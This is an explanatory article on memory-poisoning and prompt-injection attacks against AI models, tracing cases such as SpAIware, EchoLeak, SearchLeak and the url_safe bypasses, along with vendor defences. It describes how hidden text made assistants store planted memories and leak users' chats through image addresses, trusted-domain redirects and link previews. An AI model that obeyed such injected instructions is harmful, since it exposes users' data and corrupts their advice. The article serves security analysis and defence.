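# Closing data exfiltration channels instead of blocking poisoned memory writes

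## What is a memory-poisoning attack, and at which points can it be stopped?

In a memory-poisoning attack, an attacker plants text in an AI assistant's long-term memory, where it influences conversations the attacker takes no part in. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's account, only a web page, email or shared document that the assistant reads. Security researchers have used such attacks to make an assistant send a user's conversations to an outside server, and to plant false facts and preferences, which can do harm even if no data leaves. A vendor can block the channels through which data leaves or guard what is written to memory, but these two defenses do not stop the same attacks.

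### How an assistant remembers

A chat assistant runs on a large language model, a program that produces text and keeps nothing between conversations. For each reply, the model receives a block of text called the context, which contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any page or file the user has brought in. To provide memory, the assistant's software stores texts about the user, called saved memories, and adds some or all of them to the context of later chats.

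OpenAI added this memory feature to ChatGPT in April 2024. That year, the security researcher Johann Rehberger examined ChatGPT's system prompt and described it in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* on his blog, Embrace The Red. He found a new tool called "bio" for recording memories and a section at the end of the prompt that listed them. A saved memory is therefore more text in the model's input, and in ChatGPT it appeared alongside the developer's own instructions.

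Memories can be written in two ways. In the first, the chat model writes them during the conversation with a tool call, a short structured command that tells the software what to store. ChatGPT's saved memories began this way, and according to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) they depended on strong cues, such as a user asking the assistant to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In the second, a separate memory manager goes through the conversation and stores what seems useful, without any command from the chat model. Mem0, a memory component that developers attach to their own assistants, works this way, as does the background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming", which has drawn on users' past chats since April 2025. The 2026 version of dreaming also revises old entries, for example by changing a planned trip to a past one after its date.

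The change makes a poisoned memory harder to notice. When ChatGPT wrote a memory by tool call in 2024, a "Memory updated" notice appeared above the reply, and the user could click it to inspect the new entry. Users of the newer system get a summary page, which OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says may leave out details. The help page also lists what can feed memory, depending on plan and region: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library, and content from connected apps such as Gmail, where much of most people's mail is written by strangers.

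*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) further divides memory writes into direct and inferred writes. In a direct write, the agent follows an explicit instruction to remember something. An inferred write happens when the model judges that something fits a standing policy of keeping relevant information, condenses a long conversation to save space, or turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. An attacker can target an inferred write with a plausible statement of fact instead of a command, which a filter that looks for suspicious commands would miss.

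### Indirect prompt injection

A stranger's text can cause a memory write through indirect prompt injection, where the assistant reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if the user had given them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter has a model check CVs against a job's requirements. One applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does.

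The title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that attack completely by having the database treat commands and data separately. A language model predicts what comes next from a single run of text, with no division between commands and data, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

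Without memory, an injection usually lasts only as long as its text stays in the context, so the attacker has to get the hidden instructions in front of the model again for every new conversation. With memory, as Dash and colleagues point out, one successful write is enough. The text also gains credibility, because content from a stranger's web page later reappears as information about the user. The systems they describe have no robust way of tracking provenance (which source a memory came from), so nothing in the later chat marks the entry as foreign.

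### The steps and their notation

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, set out the attack in a notation that is useful for locating defences. Let M be the user's memory bank, meaning everything the assistant has saved. The user's input U has two parts, written U = (q, d), where q is the request and d is whatever content comes with it, such as a web page. W stands for the writing mechanism, whether a tool call or a separate manager. After the assistant has dealt with U, the memory bank is

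M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

which is the old memories together with whatever W has added. In a later chat the user gives a new input U′. The retrieval mechanism R selects memories from M′, the model's generation step G takes them in along with the input, and the reply y comes out:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The attacker in this model controls only the document d. He cannot see the memory bank, does not know the system prompt, and takes no part in the later chat. He replaces the harmless d with d_adv, the same document plus hidden instructions, to get a particular memory, m_adv, stored. Three things must then happen for the attack to succeed.

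1. Injection: m_adv ∈ W(q, d_adv, M). The attacker's memory is among those the assistant writes.
2. Retrieval: m_adv ∈ R(U′, M′). The assistant's software brings that memory into a later chat.
3. Adversarial use: the reply y serves the attacker's goal and not what the user wanted.

Pulipaka and colleagues score each of the three conditions as 1 or 0 and multiply the scores, so if any one stage fails, the whole attack fails. The injection rate of up to 99.8% that they measured on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is therefore not a rate of successful attacks. Data theft has a fourth condition, which is that the data must reach a server the attacker can read. Their formula leaves this condition out because many attacks succeed without it.

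This notation simplifies real systems. The union sign implies that memories only accumulate, whereas a process like dreaming rewrites them. The stored text may also differ from the attacker's wording. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the writing step may summarise, compress or rephrase its input. Pulipaka and colleagues allowed for this by having another language model judge whether the stored memory kept the intended meaning.

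Retrieval varies the most between systems. Some assistants place every saved memory in every chat, so the second condition always holds. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT this way, though OpenAI's current help page describes something more selective. Mem0 retrieves the memories closest in meaning to the user's question, and other systems have a separate model choose. With selective retrieval, a poisoned memory about investments tends to be retrieved only when the user asks about money. An attacker can make retrieval more likely by phrasing the memory to resemble the questions they expect the user to ask.

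### One web page, two endings

Suppose a user asks her assistant to summarise an online article about index funds. Someone has added a paragraph to the page in white type on a white background, so she cannot see it, but the assistant receives it with the rest of the text. The assistant gives her a decent summary and also saves a memory.

In one version of the story, the memory is an instruction to send every message she writes to an outside server. A week later she asks for help with a letter to her landlord. Because the memory is in its context, the model puts her words into a web address on that server, and the app contacts the address (a later section explains how this can happen without a click). The attacker now has the letter and will also receive the messages she writes after it.

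In the other version, the attacker plants a false memory that she prefers a certain broker. Two months later she asks where to open an account, and the assistant recommends that broker, perhaps citing a preference she never stated. The attacker learns nothing about her and may never find out that the attack worked, but he profits if she signs up.

An outbound control restricts the routes by which an assistant or its app can send data outside. It can protect the letter by blocking the app from contacting the unknown server. It can't help in the broker case, where the only output is an answer on her own screen. A write guard works earlier, by restricting what the assistant may store, from which source or with whose approval. A guard that blocked memories based only on a web page's content would have stopped both attacks on the day she read the article.

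A write guard has to catch every poisoned memory, because any that gets through is there for every later chat. It also doesn't help when a hidden instruction gets the assistant to leak data in the same conversation, with no memory involved.

Both endings of the thought experiment have real counterparts. In September 2024, Rehberger published a demonstration of the server version against ChatGPT's macOS app in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. OpenAI closed the channel that carried the data out, but according to Rehberger, a website could still write memories afterwards.

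The broker version has turned up in marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, telling assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Its researchers counted over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The text reaches the assistant through a link that fills in the prompt, not through a page it is reading, but it is meant to create the same sort of memory. The count covers attempts and does not establish how many assistants stored anything. Advertisers seem to have started using the technique already, although David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that so far it is mainly researchers who demonstrate it. His view may still be true of criminals.

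### Confidentiality and integrity

Security engineers call the two endings a loss of confidentiality and a loss of integrity. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a US federal standard, defines a loss of confidentiality as "the unauthorized disclosure of information". The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". For an assistant with a memory, the practical test of integrity is whether its advice and actions still follow from what the user actually told it.

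The broker memory breaks only integrity. The server memory breaks integrity when the assistant stores it and confidentiality when the letter goes out. An outbound control therefore prevents only part of the damage in the server case. It keeps the letter private, but the instruction remains in the memory bank, and the assistant may keep trying to obey it in later chats. Integrity can also fail without an attacker. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summarising process that turns a user's tentative remark into an established fact.

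### Four places for a control

A vendor can intervene at any of the three conditions identified by Pulipaka and colleagues, or at a fourth point, when data leaves. In the table, each control is assumed to work.

| Place | What the control does | Server memory | Broker memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Refuses to store the text, or asks the user first | Stops it | Stops it |
| Retrieval | Keeps suspect memories out of later chats | Stops it | Stops it |
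| Use | Checks a reply or action that rests on a memory | Stops it if sending needs approval | Stops it only if the check exposes the false preference |
| Exit | Refuses to contact the outside server | Keeps the data in | No effect |

Lin and colleagues instead divide the process into six phases, adding storage, the spread of memories between agents, and the clean-up afterwards. They also point out that the best place to intervene may not be the phase where the poison entered.

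Controls on memory writes act late when a separate manager does the writing. The manager runs only after the assistant has taken in the hostile page, and Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that defences cannot act on the fly. A screen at retrieval offers another chance to stop the attack, but without provenance it can only check a memory's wording, and a planted preference for a broker reads exactly like a real one. Combining the two controls can still help. *AM-Sentry*, the defence in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), combines a policy on what the agent may save with a screen on what it retrieves, and its strictest version almost completely blocked the paper's attack on most of the models tested. Because the same paper introduces both the attack and the defence, the result is promising but not an independent test.

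The broker memory is hard to catch when the model uses it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that poisoned memories had the most effect when they looked like helpful background to the task, because the model could then satisfy the user's request and the attacker's aim in one answer. Software can require approval for sending a private letter to an unknown server because that is unusual, but recommending a broker to someone who has asked for one is ordinary service.

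OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two terms from software security, "source" and "sink", for what an attacker needs. A source is a way to influence the system. A sink, which is the exit, is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as passing information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. An outbound control removes the sink or requires confirmation before the assistant uses it. With the broker memory, the sink is the assistant's ability to answer the user's question, which a vendor cannot remove.

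## What did OpenAI fix after the 2024 attack on ChatGPT's memory, and what did it leave?

OpenAI had known for more than a year about the exfiltration channel that the 2024 attack used. In early April 2023, Rehberger reported that a hidden instruction could make ChatGPT send a conversation to an outside server without the user clicking anything. The model would write an image link into its reply, with the user's data in the link's address. The app had to request that address to display the image, which sent the data to the attacker.

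OpenAI had no bug bounty programme yet, so Rehberger reported the flaw by email. Almost three years later, in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he recalls "little traction or appetite to fix the problem". TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw* says he received no response, but his own posts mention lengthy discussions with OpenAI that April. Microsoft fixed the same flaw in Bing Chat in May 2023 with a browser rule that generally stopped the chat page from loading images.

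### A check in one app

ChatGPT's leak stayed open until December 2023. That month, Rehberger was still able to demonstrate it live, sending a volunteer's conversation to his own server. The next morning, he noticed that ChatGPT's web app had begun sending each image address to an OpenAI service called url_safe and loading the image only if the service approved it. This stopped the simple version of the attack, though he could still get a few characters out.

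OpenAI had built the check into the web app rather than the servers that all its apps share, so every other app would need its own version. The iPhone app had none that month. Rehberger guessed that OpenAI chose the web app for speed, because it displays a reply while the model is still writing it. He pointed out the iPhone app's gap in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* and suggested moving the check to the server. In 2024 OpenAI shipped apps for macOS and Android with the same gap.

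### The false memories of May 2024

In February 2024 OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of its users. The announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), has a short passage on privacy and safety that covers the user's own information, such as how to keep ChatGPT from storing health details unasked. The passage doesn't mention memories that come from somebody else.

Rehberger tried three ways of getting someone else's text into a chat and described the results on Embrace The Red that May. The first was a Google Doc opened through ChatGPT's new Google Drive connection. ChatGPT saved every bullet point in the document as a separate memory. An uploaded image also worked. He could plant dozens of memories at once, and a different injection deleted all existing memories. According to Fox News, he got ChatGPT to believe that its user was a flat-earther aged 102 whose home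 was the Matrix.

Rehberger had met no resistance with documents and images, but his third route, web pages, failed at first. ChatGPT fetched his test page and did not call the memory tool. He wondered whether OpenAI had added a write guard, such as software that disables the memory tool once a web page's text enters the conversation. Such a guard would work however the attacker phrased the page. He then found that the attack sometimes worked if he combined the memory request with a request for a picture, or tied it to something the user would say later, so he concluded that the resistance came from a language model's judgement. By the time of his follow-up, Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, his pages could add or delete memories almost every time.

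OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed because outsiders could now alter a user's stored profile and thereby every later conversation. He recommended that ChatGPT stop calling tools automatically once outside text is in the chat, or at least let the user decide first. He also wanted a limit on how many memories one exchange could add, and a confirmation before any mass deletion. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) reports that OpenAI decided ChatGPT need not ask the user before it saves a memory, but gives no reason for the decision.

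Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* describes an attack in which a planted memory made ChatGPT answer every question with a notice that it was down for maintenance. The attack sends out no data, but it leaves the user without a working assistant until she finds and deletes the memory.

### SpAIware, June 2024

In June Rehberger sent OpenAI a second report, with a video of a complete attack on the macOS app. He later named it SpAIware. It began with the same kind of memory write as in May, but the text that ChatGPT saved was now an instruction to pass on the user's conversations. The attack ran as follows:

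1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page or document that contains the attacker's instructions.
2. ChatGPT calls its memory tool and saves the instruction.
3. The user starts a new chat about something else. ChatGPT's software puts the saved memories into the context, and the model obeys the planted one by adding an image link to its reply, with the user's words in the address.
4. The macOS app requests the image without checking the address, and the attacker's server records it.

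The last two steps repeat as long as the user keeps chatting, and the attacker receives ChatGPT's answers as well as the user's messages. The image can be invisible, so the replies look normal. In July, the text on Rehberger's test page stopped working. He doesn't say what changed, but he soon found another wording that worked and used it in the published video.

### Why memory made the leak last

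Without memory, the image leak would have exposed only one conversation. But ChatGPT in 2024 placed all saved memories in each new chat, so a single visit to a page could expose the user's later conversations, even on unrelated subjects.

Deleting the chat in which the page appeared would not have removed the planted memory. According to OpenAI's announcement, memories aren't linked to specific conversations, and the user has to delete the memory itself. Memories aren't linked to one app either, so a user could presumably have picked up the planted memory in the web app, where url_safe blocked the image, and begun leaking data when she next opened ChatGPT on her Mac.

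Rehberger also saw that an attacker could change ChatGPT's instructions after planting a memory. The memory can contain an instruction to keep fetching new ones from a central server, an arrangement security researchers call command and control. He described this as technically possible in September 2024 and demonstrated it at Black Hat Europe later that year.

### The fix of September 2024

OpenAI closed the leak in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app, about three months after the June report. Rehberger presented the attack publicly on 20 September. In his post on Embrace The Red, he wrote that OpenAI had not fixed the hacking of memories and that a website or document "can still invoke the memory tool to store arbitrary memories". The Hacker News also described the patch as closing the exfiltration vector. Neither account suggests that the update removed instructions already planted, and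 Rehberger told users to check their memories for suspicious entries.

Blocking the image request was a sound way to stop this leak because it works even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) formalizes this argument. In one example, an assistant reads a hostile email and tries to send the user's account number to the attacker by fetching a web address. The attacker receives nothing because a separate monitoring program has withdrawn the fetching tool. Dongol proves a general result of this kind for assistants whose plan is fixed before they read anything untrusted. The proof doesn't directly apply to ChatGPT, whose model chooses its tool calls as it works. The proof also doesn't cover attacks that change what an assistant does without leaking anything, which OpenAI's patch didn't address either.

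The patch also protects only the apps that include the check, and an app without it would let any surviving SpAIware memory start sending data again. OpenAI had already left the check out of at least one app after December 2023. In a later retrospective, Rehberger still lists this as a risk because a developer at OpenAI may not know the check exists.

Other attackers could still write to ChatGPT's memory. The security firm Tenable later found that text on ordinary websites, such as blog comments, could plant memories that leaked a user's data. Its advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, lists the flaw as unpatched.

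### Same write, different outcome

In two reports in 2024, Rehberger showed that untrusted content could write to ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI closed the first report without treating it as a security issue, but released a patch after the second. The obvious difference is that the second report, in June, also showed a user's data being sent to someone else's server.

That difference matters under OpenAI's bounty rules. The version on Bugcrowd, a platform through which companies reward people who report flaws, describes model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and sends them to a separate form. What a model writes in reply to a prompt earns no reward unless it has a further security impact that OpenAI can verify directly. A server log full of someone's messages is easy to verify. A false belief about the user's age looks much more like odd model output,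 although the user may be living with it for months. (OpenAI has since opened a safety bounty which, according to SecurityWeek, does cover prompt injection by third parties.)

The leak was probably also easier to fix. OpenAI already had url_safe and needed to add it to another app, but it had no comparable check for the memory tool. The two reports therefore don't show how much OpenAI treated the problems differently because a data leak is serious and how much because it already had a fix.

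OpenAI had not responded quickly to a data leak alone before. It took eight months to add a check to the web app, and it released the Mac app without one even though Rehberger had already warned publicly about that omission. By the end of May 2024, OpenAI had heard about both parts of SpAIware, the image leak and the memory write, but it fixed the Mac app only after he combined them and showed the result on video.

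### OpenAI's side

OpenAI has said little publicly about its reasoning. In a statement printed by Fox News, it called prompt injection "an area of ongoing research" and said it responds to new techniques both in the model and in the application around it, which is where url_safe belongs. In the model, it uses what it calls the instruction hierarchy, training the model to give the developer's and the user's instructions priority over text it finds elsewhere. This fairly describes what OpenAI did in 2024, when the model showed some resistance to instructions in web pages and OpenAI added a software check against the image leak. Rehberger had asked in May for a software check on the memory tool as well, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the statement why it didn't add one.

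The same article says that OpenAI took the May report seriously and mitigated the problem. This contradicts Rehberger's dated timeline, in which OpenAI closed the May report and acted on the one from June. The article seems to have merged the two reports. The timeline is one party's account, but it is more precise than the article. The article also says that the new Mac version encrypts conversations, which neither Rehberger nor The Hacker News mentions in connection with this flaw.

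OpenAI did advise users on checking their memories. When it extended the feature to free accounts on 5 September 2024, it announced that ChatGPT would now tell users when it had updated a memory, and that they could review everything stored and remove what they didn't want. OpenAI credited the change to feedback from its earlier test. Rehberger had already seen the "Memory updated" notice in May and had been telling people to watch for it. The notice appears after the memory has been saved, so the protection depends on the user checking the entry and recognizing that it is wrong. She might overlook a preference for a certain broker, though an order to send messages to a strange server would stand out.

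Removing a memory has become more laborious since then. On its current help page, OpenAI tells users who want to remove a remembered detail to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared it, and any copy in their files or connected apps. For a planted memory, that would include the attacker's document or email. OpenAI also says that a newer feature, Sources, can list below a reply the past chats, files or emails that shaped it. A user who gets a strange recommendation might be able to use this list to trace where it came from, although OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor.

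## How does displaying an image or a link leak data, and how do vendors prevent it?

OpenAI's 2024 patch for the Mac app dealt with images, but links can also leak data. A link can send data out when the user clicks it, and some chat apps contact the linked site without a click to fetch a preview.

### How an answer turns into a web request

Chat models format their replies in markdown, a notation in which an image is a short description followed by a web address. The app converts this into an HTML image tag, and the browser requests the address to display the picture. Whatever follows the domain name, such as the user's words in the SpAIware attack, goes to the site's server with the request. Websites commonly log the addresses people request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, so the data leaks even if the server returns no picture.

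A link sends the same kind of request, but only when the user clicks it. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor reported such a leak in Slack AI, the assistant built into the workplace chat app Slack. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), summarises the case. A user has an API key, a kind of password for software, stored in a private channel. The attacker posts instructions in a public channel, and Slack AI then shows the user a link whose address contains the key. Clicking the link sends the key to the attacker.

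Link unfurling can leak data without a click. When a link appears in a conversation, the chat app fetches the page to show a title and a picture. This was fairly harmless when people typed the links, but if a model writes the link, the fetch can send out the user's data before they read the message.

### Removing outside images

An app that never loads images from outside servers can't leak data through them. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a sanitizer for the Gemini assistant that finds outside image addresses in a reply and doesn't render them. Because Gemini doesn't have to judge which sites are safe, an attacker gains nothing by finding a trusted site to misuse. The drawback is that users don't see outside pictures they might have wanted, such as a photo of a hotel.

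Google had dealt with an image leak before, in a tool for developers. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* says Google took 22 minutes to confirm that Rehberger had reported a security issue it would fix. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes later outside tests of Gemini, which also found that images and links were filtered or restricted. The researchers say this is why they looked for a tool that could send the data instead. According to a summary by the news aggregator daily.dev, a later Google post still lists URL sanitization among Gemini's fixed rules.

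Google has not applied the same rule to all its products. In November 2025 a researcher reported that Antigravity, Google's new programming tool, could leak data through markdown images, and Google classed this as intended behaviour. Willison adds in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that Google's bug bounty page for Antigravity listed data exfiltration by prompt injection as a known issue. Google said it was working on a fix but would not pay for further reports in the meantime.

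### Domain allowlists and EchoLeak

Many companies want their assistants to show some outside images, so they allow images only from certain domains. A website can make the browser enforce this restriction by sending a content security policy with the page that lists the allowed domains. Microsoft used such a policy to fix Bing Chat in 2023.

A content security policy is a useful second barrier because the browser blocks a forbidden image even if the company's own filter missed it. However, the browser checks only the server it contacts. If that server forwards the request elsewhere, the policy doesn't cover the second request.

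EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, took advantage of this. Copilot is a workplace assistant that can search an employee's email, files and Teams chats. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could steal this data by sending the employee a single email, which the employee didn't have to open. Copilot would retrieve the email when the employee asked about a related subject, so the researchers wrote it to cover many subjects.

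Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the email got past Microsoft's defences. A classifier was supposed to catch incoming prompt injections. The researchers phrased their instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let them through. Microsoft also removed outside links and images from Copilot's replies, but the filter missed some of the ways to write them in markdown.

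The content security policy still blocked the attacker's server, but it allowed some Microsoft domains, including a Teams service that fetches any address passed to it. The researchers had Copilot write an image address that pointed to this service and contained the address of the attacker's server, with the stolen data at the end. The browser requested the image from the Teams service, as the policy allowed, and the service then fetched the attacker's address, which delivered the data.

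Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application. In earlier demonstrations, including SpAIware, the user had to point the assistant at the hostile page or document. EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's context, such as the chat history. Microsoft said no customers were affected.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May, before the public advisory on 11 June. Microsoft made the change on its servers, so customers didn't have to update anything.

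Besides blocking the ways data can leave, Microsoft also limited what Copilot reads. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips images and the problematic type of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. The drawback is that these changes leave out some email that might be relevant to a question.

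In 2026 the security firm Varonis got data past Copilot's policy again. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that begins when the user clicks a microsoft.com link containing a prompt. Copilot follows the prompt, searches the user's mailbox and writes an image into its answer. Microsoft's filter turned such images into plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. By then the browser had already requested the image, because it displayed the answer as it arrived.

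That request went to bing.com, which the policy allowed. Bing's image search servers then fetched the attacker's address. The Next Web reports that Microsoft registered the flaw on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical. Microsoft has since patched it. A year after EchoLeak, Copilot's allowlist still included a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. Taler recommends that companies search their allowlists for such services and clean an answer as the browser renders it.

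Willison's collection includes two more failures, at the sales software company Salesforce and the email app Superhuman. The table lists them with the Copilot cases.

| Product | What the allowlist permitted | How data could reach an attacker | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | A Teams service | The service fetched any address passed to it | Microsoft changed its servers in May 2025 |
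| Salesforce Agentforce | A domain whose registration had expired | Researchers registered the domain and read its logs | By September 2025 Salesforce had corrected the list and restricted links to untrusted sites |
| Superhuman | docs.google.com | Google Forms, on the same domain, stores data sent in an address | Superhuman had issued a fix by January 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak) | bing.com | Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address | Microsoft had patched it by late June 2026 |

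The Salesforce case shows that an allowlist can become unsafe without anyone editing it. Superhuman's allowlist included a Google domain, but any Google user can create a form there and read what it collects. A company with an allowlist therefore has to know what every service on each domain does, including services the company never uses.

Microsoft (2025) lists "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences, meaning that software applies a fixed rule even if an attacker has manipulated the model. Such a rule reliably blocks the methods it covers, but SearchLeak and EchoLeak both used routes that Microsoft hadn't covered.

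New features can also create new leaks. In May 2026 Willison described one in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that could email its own user without approval. These emails could contain external images that loaded when the user opened the message, and an attacker could use them to obtain download links for the user's files. Willison doesn't mention a fix. The security company Checkmarx claims that Microsoft declined to commit to fixing a zero-click image leak in Copilot Chat because it didn't consider the leak a vulnerability. This is Checkmarx's own account, and the company sells security products, but the claim doesn't fit well with Microsoft's stated approach.

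### OpenAI's url_safe check

With url_safe, OpenAI checks each address separately instead of giving the browser a list. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* explains that the function sends every image or link address it recognises in a chat to ChatGPT's servers, which reply whether it is safe. Each app had to request this check itself, and the Mac app in the SpAIware attack didn't.

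OpenAI didn't publish the rules behind the verdict. Tenable's researchers concluded from their tests that it depended on how trustworthy the domain was, what subdomain and parameters the address contained, and what had happened in the conversation. They also found that bing.com addresses always passed.

This exception was a serious weakness because each Bing search result has a bing.com address that redirects to the actual site, so anyone whose page is in Bing's index has a bing.com address leading to it. The attacker can't add the user's data to the end of these addresses because they can't be changed, but Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) describes a way around this. The researchers had Bing index a separate page for every letter of the alphabet, and ChatGPT then spelled out the data by displaying the matching links one after another.

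Tenable combined this bypass with a planted memory in a demonstration on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The memory was written as a user preference for including the leak in every response, and ChatGPT included it in each conversation. SpAIware had done the same through an app without url_safe, but Tenable's attack worked with that check running.

Tenable reported the Bing bypass in December 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged the report the same day. Tenable's timeline then shows six requests for an update, the last on 4 March 2025. OpenAI's only recorded step in those months was to add another person to the conversation. The advisory lists the flaw as unresolved.

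Rehberger had reported bypasses of his own in October 2024. In 2025 he found that some still worked and used one to steal a user's chat history, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. By then, a new ChatGPT feature placed content from recent conversations in the system prompt, and a hidden instruction in a PDF or web page could make the model copy this content into an image address. Unlike SpAIware, which could only collect what the user wrote after the attack, this leak also exposed earlier conversations and didn't require a planted memory.

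To receive the data, Rehberger needed a domain that url_safe trusted and whose request logs he could read. He found two, windows.net and apache.org. Microsoft owns windows.net and lets its cloud customers open storage accounts there and see the requests those accounts receive. Rehberger opened an account, and ChatGPT sent the chat history to it. The flaw is much the same as Superhuman's, since the check trusted a domain where strangers can rent space.

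Rehberger asked OpenAI about a fix several times during the month before he published but received no update, so he withheld the text of his injection. He also recommended that OpenAI publish the list of trusted domains and let business customers set their own.

Around August 2025 OpenAI strengthened the check. According to a later Embrace The Red post, this stopped the chat-history leak and the bypasses that Rehberger had shown at Black Hat Europe in 2024. It is less clear whether or when OpenAI closed the Bing route. Tenable wrote in November 2025 that it had worked with OpenAI to fix "some of the vulnerabilities", but did not specify which. It added that several of its demonstrations still worked on GPT-5.

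In January 2026, OpenAI wrote that lists of trusted sites fail because many legitimate websites redirect visitors elsewhere, and that strict lists produce so many false alarms that people learn to click through them. OpenAI now uses a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise, it has to try another site or show the user a warning first. The same rule covers pages that the assistant opens itself.

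The rule would stop the windows.net leak whether or not windows.net is trusted. An address ending in a user's chat history didn't exist until the model wrote it, so the crawler can't have recorded it. An address the crawler has recorded is therefore unlikely to contain that user's private data.

An attacker can still leak data through the model's choice of address. If the attacker has N pages in OpenAI's index, each request reveals at most log₂ N bits by showing which page the model chose. With 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, each request can leak about 5.2 bits, or one character. A ten-character password would take ten requests and a 2,000-character message would take 2,000, whereas before the change a single address could carry a long stretch of text.

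Rehberger had described this trick in 2023, and early in 2026 he considered it still usable. A blog of moderate size probably has 36 indexed pages already, and an attacker could prepare thousands to send more data with each request. The trick can fail in practice because requests may arrive in the wrong order, and a browser that has just loaded an image may not request it again, so the second "l" in "hello" could go missing. Rehberger suggests making the trick harder by refusing to load the same address twice in one session, although some data could still get out. He still calls the new rule "a significant improvement". The rule makes it much harder to steal whole conversations, but something as short as a password or a medical diagnosis could still leak.

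In 2025 Rehberger also noticed that url_safe was no longer visible in the app. OpenAI doesn't specify in its explanation where the check runs, but if it has moved the check to its servers, new apps might no longer need their own version.

### Warnings on clicked links

Vendors are more reluctant to remove links than images, because an answer without links is hard to verify. Google removes only the links it considers suspicious, based on Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites. It replaces the address with the words "suspicious link removed". This should work well against known phishing sites, but a server that an attacker set up yesterday may not have a bad reputation yet.

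Google also adds a confirmation page for links in Colab, its online notebook for running code. The app puts a google.com address in front of each link, and the user sees the page before continuing. Rehberger reports on his blog, Embrace The Red, that Google had already stopped images from leaking data in Colab after he disclosed the problem. He thought scammers could still use links to have the assistant send a user straight to a Google Meet call.

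OpenAI shows a warning when its crawler hasn't seen the address. The dialog displays the address, with a notice that the link may share data from the conversation with another site, and lets the user copy or open the link. This helps if she can see her own words in the address, but if the model has encoded them as a string of letters and digits, she can't tell what she'd be sending.

A user may also trust a link because of where it appears. Tenable used a comment on a blog post to make ChatGPT add a link to a malicious site at the end of its summary. The user had asked for the summary and had no particular reason to suspect the link. The link used the Bing bypass, so url_safe didn't remove it.

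### Switching link previews off

Link previews present a different problem because the company that makes the assistant often doesn't control the app that displays the assistant's messages. In Slack, for example, Slack's own software fetches the preview, so a content security policy on the assistant developer's website has no effect on it.

Developers can ask Slack not to fetch links in their app's messages. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) passes on Rehberger's advice to turn off previews with two options, one for links and one for media. The assistant's code sets these options, so every developer who connects an assistant to Slack has to know about them.

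PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, an AI agent that many people talk to through messaging apps, leaked data through link previews when users connected it to Telegram with the default configuration, which did not use the safe setting. A hidden instruction made the agent write a link with private data in its address, and the preview sent the data out as soon as the message appeared.

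Users can fix this by turning off Telegram previews with one line in OpenClaw's configuration file. PromptArmor confirmed that this stopped the leak. With previews off, the attacker needs the user to click the link. PromptArmor reports no change to the default, so users are protected only if they know about the problem and edit the file.

PromptArmor set up a website where people can test their own combination of agent and messaging app, and it suspects that many other combinations have the same weakness. It wants messaging companies to let users turn off link previews for particular chats. Users could then keep previews in chats with friends but turn them off in chats with an agent that can read their email.

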